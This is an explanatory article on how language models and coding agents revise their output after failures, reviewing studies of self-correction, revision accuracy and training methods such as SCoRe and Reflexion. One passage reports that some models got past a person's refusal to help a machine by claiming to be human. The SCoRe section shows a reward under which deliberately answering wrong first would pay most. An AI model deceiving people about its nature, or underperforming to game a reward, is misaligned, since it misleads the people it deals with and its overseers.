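# Self-correction in language models after failed attempts, and whether adapting to appear human shows goal-directed behaviour

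## How a language model makes a second attempt

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots run on language models, and so do agents, which run a model in a loop to act through tools, read the results and act again. Both make mistakes, and they often change their approach afterwards. Researchers call this self-correction, which means that a model revises its own earlier output to try to fix an error in it.

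In an ordinary programming case, a company's software sets each subscription's renewal date by adding 365 days to the start date, so some renewals fall a day early around leap years. A user asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent changes the code to keep the day and month and raise the year by one, then runs the project's tests. One test, for a subscription that began on 29 February, fails with the error message "day is out of range for month". The agent then changes the code to move such renewals to 28 February, and the tests pass.

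A programmer watching this would say that the agent saw its mistake and fixed it. Explaining the mechanism takes longer and starts with how the model produces text.

### One token at a time

A model doesn't write a sentence or a program in one piece. Its unit is the token: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. To choose the next token, the model turns all the text so far into a list of numbers, compares that list with a stored list for each entry in the vocabulary, and so gives every entry a score. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores *z* into probabilities:

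*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is a setting called temperature. Software called the decoder then picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The whole computation runs again for the next token.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next moves. The model scores them 2.5 (look up the order), 1.35 (escalate the case), 1.0 (ask a clarifying question) and −1.0 (deny the request). The table gives the resulting probabilities at three temperatures. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the chance that two independent draws select different moves.

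| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.53 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.68 |

Picking tokens at random in this way is called sampling. At temperature 1, two copies of the toy agent given the same request would make different first moves more than half the time, even before anything has failed. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that two samples of real code can differ by as little as a renamed variable or as much as the choice of algorithm.

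Repeated runs at temperature 0 often differ, even though the decoder always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines why. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests together can shift the tokens' scores slightly, sometimes enough to make a different token the most probable.

A single token can affect whether an attempt succeeds. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 real software problems and looked for where the runs diverged. In one problem, involving the Paginator component of the web framework Django, two runs at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, put its new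 code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. Once one token differs, the model computes every later probability from a different text, so small differences tend to grow.

The baseline for claims about second attempts is repeated sampling, in which an agent attempts the same problem several times, each time with no information from the other runs. This improves results without any correction. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the problems on an average single run, but in five independent runs it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% all five times. So when an agent fails, tries again and succeeds, the success alone doesn't show that it learned from the failure.

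### The text behind the second attempt

Sampling explains why the renewal agent's second edit might differ from its first, but not why the second edit dealt with 29 February in particular. Explaining that requires looking at the context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including both input and output.

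OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a convenient example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what goes into its context and in what order. An ordinary program assembles general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the agent's permissions and the name of the current folder, then adds the user's request and sends everything to the model. The model outputs either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back. This cycle is the agent loop, and one user request can set off hundreds of rounds.

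The renewal agent's two attempts are two calls to the same function, the second with a longer input. That input contains the bug report, the first edit, the command that ran the tests and the error about the day being out of range. Given this text, code that handles 29 February is far more probable than it was before. At this level of description, reading the error is just this change in probability. Bolin adds that Codex resends the full history every time and that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one.

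Part of that input is the model's own reasoning. Many models generate a chain of thought, text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts, by the same token-by-token process as everything else. This text is a product of the model rather than a log of the computation that produced it. The two Paginator runs diverged in their chains of thought, before either had touched a file. Codex keeps the reasoning in the input for the next call, so a second attempt can build on the thinking behind the first, including its errors. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checks individual claims in coding agents' chains of thought and follows their effect into the finished code.

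When a job grows too long for the model's context window, Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, replace the conversation with a summary and continue from there, which engineers call compaction. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and goes into the new context along with the five files the agent opened most recently. Anthropic warns that summarizing too aggressively can lose details that only turn out to matter later. If the summary omits the fact that an approach failed, the agent may well try it again.

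Agents can also keep notes in files outside their context window. A Claude model playing the video game Pokémon kept notes on which attacks worked against which opponents, and read them after its context was reset. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude Code now saves such memories automatically, whereas users previously had to ask it to.

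### Fixed weights and training

A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns text into scores, do not change in ordinary use, so the renewal agent runs on the same model after the failed test as before it. Hydari and Iqbal explain that in the scoring step, the stored list for each vocabulary entry is constant for a given version of a model, and only the list that represents the context changes. If the user closed the session and started again with no notes, the agent would be just as likely as before to make the same first edit.

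Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) turned this into a method in *Reflexion*. An evaluator scores each attempt, and if it failed, a language model writes a short diagnosis. The next attempt starts with that diagnosis in its context. The method usually keeps only the last one to three diagnoses because space is limited. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample diagnosis, which begins "I failed because I modified the wrong function" and then traces the error to an import.

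The usefulness of such notes depends on how accurately the agent diagnosed its failure. *Honest Lying* (2026) examines cases in which the note is false and the agent keeps acting on it over several attempts. An agent that wrongly records that an approach always fails will not test that approach again, so it will not discover its mistake.

In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model's weights so that the token sequences in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. They repeat this many times. Suppose the model passes tests more often when it responds to an error message with a new edit than when it gives up. The adjustments will then make a new edit more probable after error messages in general, including messages that did not appear in training. After training, the developers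 release the model with its weights fixed.

Some teams train models specifically to recover from tool failures. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes a procedure that corrupts tool outputs across 557 practice environments, collects recoveries that pass an automatic check, trains a model on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes PALADIN, an earlier system that learned how to recover from such failures using a large collection of failed runs.

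The context accounts for the details of a retry, such as the special treatment of 29 February. The model's tendency to try again at all may come from training that ended months earlier, but only experiments can determine how much of it does.

### Signals of failure

An agent can respond to a failure only if something in its context shows it, and often nothing does. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 runs by coding agents that used seven models of the 2025 generation. In one run, the agent's command to move into a project folder failed without printing anything. The agent carried on as if it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work. The annotators judged that the run had been unrecoverable since step 6.

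A model can review and revise its answer with no new information from outside, either on its own or because a user asks. This is called intrinsic self-correction. Ryo Kamoi of Penn State University points out in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Communications of the ACM) that a model has to detect an error before it can correct it, and that detection is the bottleneck.

External feedback is any information that comes from outside the model. It can be as little as a single bit. When Shinn and colleagues tested their method on factual questions, the grader compared each answer with the correct one and returned only success or failure. After a failure, the model had to work out what was wrong with its answer and how to fix it.

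Error messages give a model more information than a bare report of failure, because different kinds of error point to different repairs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), which classifies the steps of coding agents, separates syntax errors, import errors, failed tests and runtime errors.

An agent can still misread an informative message, however. In another run from Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to create a shared folder and used `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. It got the reply "sudo: not found", which means only that the program wasn't installed, but concluded that it lacked permission. It then created the folder without `sudo` in the first half of a two-part command, but the second half called `sudo` again and produced the same message. The shell runs the second half of such a command only if the first half has worked, so the message was evidence that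 the folder now existed. The agent took it as further proof that it couldn't create the folder there, and eventually created it somewhere else. It had changed its approach several times in response to feedback while acting on the false belief that it lacked permission.

Across the whole set, 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs encountered visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but 92% of the successful runs responded to one while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of the failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether a signal appears than on whether the agent acts on it. That is probably right in part, but the comparison is uneven because only failed runs reach a point of no return. In those runs, the median first signal came at about step 16 and the median point of no return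 at about step 12, so many signals arrived too late for any response to count.

The remaining source of feedback is a person. In Bolin's example, a user looks at a diagram that Codex has drawn and objects that the bike shed is missing. The objection goes into the context as text, just as a test result would. But unlike a test, which gives the same result whoever wrote the code, a person can ask who is making a request, and may help a human colleague but refuse a machine. The person's belief about the agent can then be the obstacle, and some models have got past it by claiming to be human.

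When a language model changes its approach after a failure, it could be sampling again from the same probabilities, responding to new text in its context, following a habit learned in training, or carrying out a step in a plan that already allowed for the failure. A separate question is what the change shows about the model's goals when the new approach is to appear human.

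## When revising an answer improves it

When a language model revises an answer, the revision may improve it, make it worse or make no difference, depending largely on what feedback the model has. With external feedback, such as a failed test, the model only has to work out what is wrong and fix it. In intrinsic self-correction the model has no such feedback, so only this kind of correction tests whether it can find its own errors.

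Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why a model that can correct its answer unaided didn't give the correct answer in the first place. One explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Most people can confirm that a finished sudoku is right, including many who couldn't have solved it. Whether a language model also finds checking easier than solving depends heavily on the task.

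### Repairs and breakages

A revision can repair a wrong answer, but it can also break a right one. The recovery rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate *h* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the model starts with accuracy *p*, its right answers after revision are the ones that were right and survived, *p*(1 − *h*), plus the ones that were wrong and got repaired, (1 − *p*)*r*:

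revised accuracy = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

Subtracting *p* gives the change, (1 − *p*)*r* − *ph*. So revision helps only if (1 − *p*)*r* > *ph*.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with *p* = 0.8, *r* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.1. It gets 800 right and 200 wrong. Revision repairs 60 of the wrong answers and breaks 80 of the right ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. The model is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to break a right one, but it has four times as many right answers to break. Rearranging the condition gives *p* < *r*/(*r* + *h*), so at these rates revision helps only a model that starts below 75% accuracy.

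A strong model can therefore lose accuracy by revising even if it breaks only a small share of its right answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a case from GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school maths problems. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 1,220 right at first. On revision it repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers and broke 31 of its right ones. Its recovery rate was 27% and its harm rate only 2.5%, yet it ended with four fewer right answers. That loss is well within chance, and about half of the model's chains of thought hit a length limit, so the case is weak evidence about Phi-4 in particular, but it does show how small a harm rate can cancel a decent recovery rate.

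### Success on a later try

The formula compares a revised answer with the first one. Ruling out luck also requires comparing the revised answer with repeated sampling. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, five independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one succeeds about 67% of the time.

The 67% figure holds only if every task is equally hard, and real tasks aren't. The coding agent that averaged 34.4% in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues would have solved about 88% of its problems at least once in five runs if they had all been equally hard. It solved 52.9%, because it had a good chance on some problems and hardly any on others. So researchers have to run the repeated attempts to find out what luck alone would achieve, since they can't calculate it from the average.

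A system that makes several attempts needs a way to choose among them. For code, it can keep whichever attempt passes the tests. For a maths problem with no answer key, it can take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared this method with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers and then answer again. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer, 83.0% after a debate that used nine responses, and 88.2% with a plain vote over nine independent responses, so the improvement after debate doesn't show that the criticism helped.

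### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

Two methods from March 2023 did much to popularize self-correction. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, give feedback on it, and rewrite the answer using the feedback, for up to four rounds. In one of their examples, the first draft of a program adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop. The feedback is that the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is faster, and the second draft uses it.

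Across seven tasks, the method raised scores by about 20 points on average. The largest gain came in writing replies in a conversation, where judges preferred GPT-4's revised version 74.6% of the time and its first version 25.4%. Maths scores barely improved, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback, which for ChatGPT was "everything looks good" on 94% of the maths problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in maths rose to more than five points.

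The other method was Reflexion, in which the agent writes diagnoses of its failed attempts. Shinn and colleagues reported a gain of 20 points on questions that required several Wikipedia articles. However, their grader had the correct answers, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. This fixes the harm rate *h* at zero, so revision can't lower accuracy.

Huang and colleagues measured how much such a grader helps. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, a grader with the answer key stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage correct on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

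| Model and test | First answer | Revised with grader | Revised without grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The gains disappear in every row when the grader is removed. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop on GSM8K is a net loss of 13 correct answers. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is much larger. Wrong options on that test often look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards one of these options. They also tried three wordings of the request on a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, and none improved on its first answers.

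Huang and colleagues also objected to weak first prompts. Madaan and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for text that included a long list of given words, and revision raised its coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions from the feedback step into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision lowered that to 75.1%. Much of the original gain had come from instructions that the first prompt could have included.

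Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, checked the wider literature for the same flaws. For a fair test, they mainly require the first answer to be the best the model can produce with the resources available for the revision. If a model can use a search engine to check its answer, it should also have one when writing the answer. Running code is an exception because the model must write the code first. They found no major study up to May 2024 in which a model improved its answers on general tasks under fair conditions using only feedback it was prompted to write.

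Kamoi and colleagues found that models can correct their own answers in exceptional cases where checking is unusually easy. Asked for politicians born in New York, a model can list several names and then check each one separately. In the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24, simple arithmetic is enough to check a proposed solution. Kamoi and colleagues also found that correction works with reliable external feedback, and that models can learn it through large-scale training, an approach SCoRe later pursued with reinforcement learning.

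The models in this dispute are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The objections to the experiments apply equally to newer work.

### Which tasks reward a second look

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) examined the idea that whether revision helps depends on how easy an answer is to check. They tested five models on six benchmarks, at temperature 0 and with no outside feedback. One benchmark consisted of SAT problems, in which the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one is easy. Another benchmark was the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level questions whose answers can't be checked so easily.

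The recovery and harm rates below are calculated from the changes Stav and colleagues report. All figures are percentages. The last row combines two models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT recovery | SAT harm | HLE accuracy | HLE recovery | HLE harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35 → 65 | 50 | 6 | 10 → 13 | 10 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 → 94 | 74 | 0 | 11 → 14 | 12 | 77 |
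| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79 → 93 | 68 | 1 | 14 → 20 | 17 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61 → 83 | 58 | 1 | 17 → 24 | 19 | 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 97 → 100 | 100 | 0 | 34 → 35 | 16 | 27 |

Accuracy rises everywhere, but for different reasons. On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and made almost none of their right ones wrong, as we would expect if they were finding errors. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because only 11% of its answers were right at first, so correcting even a small share of the wrong ones outweighed the losses. This looks more like replacing one guess with another than like correction, and the gain wasn't statistically significant.

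Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with repeated sampling or any other use of the same computation, so part of the SAT gain could come from simply trying again. The harm rates suggest that retrying doesn't explain the whole gain. Mistral Large failed 65% of the SAT problems at first, so a fresh attempt that ignored its earlier answers would probably have failed a fair number of the problems it had solved, even though some problems are easier than others. After revising, it failed only 6% of those it had solved. The most likely explanation is that it checked its answers and kept those that passed.

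Another benchmark, BBEH, contains many kinds of hard reasoning tasks, so the researchers could compare them within one test. Two language models rated how easy it was to verify an answer to each kind. Revision tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained only 1.4 points on the open-ended questions, from 80.9% to 82.3%. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while it reasons, which leaves less for a separate revision to fix.

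A model can also change its answer simply because it was asked to reconsider. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns when asked, and its score fell. It did not revise this often in the other tasks, and neither did the other models in Codenames.

Zhang tested far more models, 29 in all, but only ones with publicly available weights, which excluded the leading commercial models. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The individual answers could be verified for only two of these 82 results, so the counts are better evidence of how much the effect varies than of its exact size.

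Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gained the most on GSM8K, rising 25.5 points from 17.4% to 43.0%. It corrected 381 wrong answers but also changed 44 of its 230 right answers (19.1%) to wrong ones. A company that looked only at the final accuracy would miss those losses.

The starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low. Llama 2, an older but larger model, scored 62% on the GSM8K questions that Huang and colleagues used. The first prompt may well have kept Llama-3.1-8B from working through the problems properly. If so, some of the 25.5-point gain came from letting it do so later. Kamoi and colleagues had warned about this kind of comparison.

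Zhang also had eleven models reconsider their BoolQ answers under five different instructions, holding the first answers fixed. The instructions ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five, but it fell least under a neutral request for a quick check. Pushing the models to change their answers increased switches from right to wrong more than switches from wrong to right. Models thus revise partly because they are asked to, whether or not they have found an error.

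Something similar may explain the good results for removing offensive content. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a model with 7 billion parameters to make its text less toxic. The text improved for about six rounds on average and then levelled off, whereas GPT-4 had got worse at maths over two rounds. But the comparison was with a model that had received no such instruction, so the model need not have found an error to improve. When Liu and colleagues inserted an immoral instruction into a few of the rounds, the model's internal activity immediately shifted towards toxicity despite the earlier instructions, so the model seems to have been following the most recent instruction.

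### The self-correction blind spot

A model that leaves an error in place may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have that knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with the statement that the answer is 3, then lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user at some length, but stops without making a correction when the error is in its own reply.

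The size of this blind spot is 1 minus the ratio of the model's accuracy when the error is its own to its accuracy when the error is the user's. A value of 0% means that the model does equally well in both cases, and 100% means that it never recovers from an error in its own reply. Fourteen openly available models averaged 64.5%. They did poorly even on trivial sums that they plainly knew how to do. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

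Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. People and models often write "Wait" just before a correction, so adding it makes a correction more likely to follow. Tsui attributes the original failure to training examples that rarely show someone making a mistake and then fixing it.

Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He averaged the difference in internal activity between errors in a user's message and the same errors in the model's own reply, which gave a direction that partly encodes whose turn the text belongs to. Shifting the model's activity along this direction, towards the state for a user's message, made it correct more of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so it must work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind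 Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, a follow-up from July 2026, notes that no earlier work formally explains why generating a token makes its error harder to detect.

Tsui planted the errors, so the 64.5% figure doesn't describe everyday use. When models were shown their own real errors, presented as someone else's, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it. Every item in the main test also contains an error, so the test measures how well models recover from errors but not whether revising harms correct answers. A model that added "Wait" to all its answers might change some correct ones to wrong ones.

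Reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long chain of thought before answering, had little or no blind spot. One reasoning model built on Llama 70B got 88.9% of the GSM8K problems right after an error from the user and 91.6% after an error in its own reply. Older pessimistic findings may therefore not apply to newer systems. However, none of the studies here tested a flagship model released in 2026, so they don't prove that the newest models correct themselves reliably.

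### What outside information adds

External feedback, such as test results, can improve both rates in the formula. If a program passes its tests, the agent can leave it alone, which keeps the harm rate low. If it fails, the error message narrows down what to change, which should raise the recovery rate.

However, information only helps a model that can use it. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight small models their own wrong reasoning together with the correct answer. Each model had to write itself a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then retry the question using it. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though the models retried only the questions they had got wrong and some of those retries would have succeeded by luck. Many hints were too general or contradicted themselves, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

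Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't diagnose its mistake when shown the correct answer is unlikely to do so without it. Their argument is persuasive for models of this size, but writing a useful hint that hides the answer is a different and possibly harder skill than fixing a mistake.

For agents, the important comparison is between one that learns about its failure and one that just starts again. Counting recoveries, as Zhao and colleagues did, can't distinguish the two. Shinn and colleagues made this comparison in ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks that an agent carries out through text, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. A simple rule ended an attempt when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. One agent then wrote a diagnosis of its failure before trying again, while the other started over without one.

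Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent that wrote diagnoses completed 130 of the 134 tasks. The agent that only retried stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points behind. It often acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, and starting again didn't fix this. The diagnoses eliminated nearly all such failures, so the agent that wrote them gained something from failure that extra attempts alone did not provide.

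Shinn and colleagues tested whether the diagnosis helped only because it carried over some memory of the previous attempt. Using the Wikipedia questions again, they gave one version of the model a record of its last attempt and another the record plus a written diagnosis. The diagnosis added a further 8 points.

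## Whether self-correction emerges from training

The agent that Shinn and colleagues tested wrote diagnoses because its designers had built that step into the program. Many newer models stop partway through a problem, write "wait" and try another method, although no program makes them do so. Researchers often call this behaviour emergent, a word they use in at least three senses. A behaviour can fit one sense without fitting the others.

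### Three senses of "emergent"

Some researchers say a behaviour emerges when developers never rewarded it specifically and it appeared while they were rewarding something else. Others say it emerges when larger or later models have it and smaller or earlier ones lack it. Others use the word for behaviour that the people who designed the training did not foresee.

Claims that a behaviour is new depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Large models often seem to gain abilities abruptly, but *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) notes a continuing dispute over whether such jumps are real or artefacts of the tests. A test can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the test counts only fully correct solutions. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it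 solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%.

Whether a behaviour was unforeseen depends on what its designers expected, so this sense says more about them than about the model.

### Teaching self-correction on purpose

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) set out to teach self-correction directly. The model solves a problem and is then told that its solution might contain an error, which it should correct if so. It gets the same instruction whether its answer was right or wrong, so it has to judge for itself whether anything needs fixing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the Google model they used for maths, scored 52.6% on its first attempts at MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 41.4% after revising.

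Kumar and colleagues tried to train a model to correct itself by imitating good corrections. They collected the model's own two-attempt records and trained it on those in which a wrong answer became right. Its accuracy still fell by 14.2 points when it revised, probably because no example showed it keeping a right answer. When they added examples in which both answers were right, revision raised accuracy by 0.4 points. They also trained the model on artificial examples that paired wrong answers with right ones, and revision then raised accuracy by 1.8 points. When they added pairs of right answers to that set, the model's revisions never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

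Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the examples contain the mistakes of the model that produced them, but the model makes different mistakes as training changes it. During training, it got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, copying corrections tended to teach the model to give its best answer first and then repeat it almost unchanged, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse.

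Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch between the training answers and the model's own, because the model trains on answers it has just produced. But the model can still collapse into repeating its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded correct second answers, both answers improved, but the second answer's advantage over the first did not grow. On the training problems, a model can get as much reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer as by learning to fix its mistakes.

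The SCoRe training method has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalizes the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Since the first answers can't improve much, the model can increase its reward only by revising them better.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where α is a constant, ideally above 1. The table shows the totals, using α = 2 as an example.

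| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

By this calculation, a model could get the highest reward by deliberately getting its first answer wrong. That doesn't seem to have happened in maths, where accuracy on first answers rose. The next table shows the results for MATH and for HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which Kumar and colleagues tested another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. The last two columns are percentages of all problems.

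| Model and test | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, MATH | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| SCoRe, MATH | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Original, HumanEval | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| SCoRe, HumanEval | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

Kumar and colleagues report that self-correction improved by 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval, measured as the change in the accuracy difference between the model's first and second answers. On MATH, revision went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, so the model mostly learned when not to change its answer. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

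Self-correction also improved accuracy more than repeated sampling alone. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, generating all 32 independently and voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

SCoRe's designers wrote a reward for self-correction, so they expected the behaviour. They also trained a version that was rewarded only for its first answer. Revising lowered this version's score by 2.4 points, compared with 11.2 for the original model. Ordinary training on right answers had removed most of the harm from revising, but revising still didn't help.

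### Rewarding the retry or the reflection

SCoRe needs its two stages partly because the model is never told whether its first answer was wrong. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) supplied that information. They trained a small maths model (1.5 billion parameters) on 8,000 questions and allowed one to five attempts at each. After a wrong answer, the model received a message saying so and asking it to try alternatives. A right answer earned +1 on any attempt, a wrong answer in the correct format earned −0.5, and anything else earned −1. Repeating a failed answer gained nothing.

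Across five maths tests, the model trained with multiple attempts per question scored 45.6% with one attempt and 52.5% with two. A control model trained with one attempt per question improved only from 42.3% to 43.2%. Both models retried only the questions they had got wrong. The second attempt corrected about 13% of the multi-attempt model's wrong answers and under 2% of the control's. With four attempts, the multi-attempt model reached 53.8%.

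The training changed what the model did after a failure, but it is less clear whether the model learned to use its failed attempt. Chung and colleagues didn't compare the retries with fresh answers to the same questions, and a model that had only learned to give a different answer each time would also have improved. The trained model's slight lead over the control on first attempts is also doubtful, because the control did better on two of the five tests.

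In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) trained models to diagnose their own failures. As in Reflexion, a model that fails writes a short reflection before it tries again. If the retry succeeds, the training rewards only the tokens of the reflection, not those of either answer, because the aim is to teach reflection in general rather than the solutions to particular tasks.

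They tested this on function calling, where a model must choose the right software tool and fill in its settings, and on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 6.0% of the Countdown problems on the first attempt and 10.2% after reflecting. Training raised these figures to 34.9% and 45.0%.

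In function calling, reflection raised the four trained models' scores by an average of 3.5 points before training and 4.7 points afterwards. Training rewarded the reflections and never the first answers, but the first answers improved more, by 7.8 points. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to write better reflections helps a model to reason in general.

The experiment also provides a little evidence about model size. Bensal and colleagues left models with about a billion parameters or fewer out of the results because those models could barely answer or reflect. Without their scores, the results don't show whether the ability to reflect appears suddenly as models get larger or grows steadily from a low level.

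### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known claim that self-correction emerges from training comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, which had learned only to continue text from web pages and books. Developers usually train a base model on worked examples before using reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step. It used reinforcement learning on maths, coding and logic problems, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer between the required markers.

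During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning can lead a model to develop problem-solving strategies on its own.

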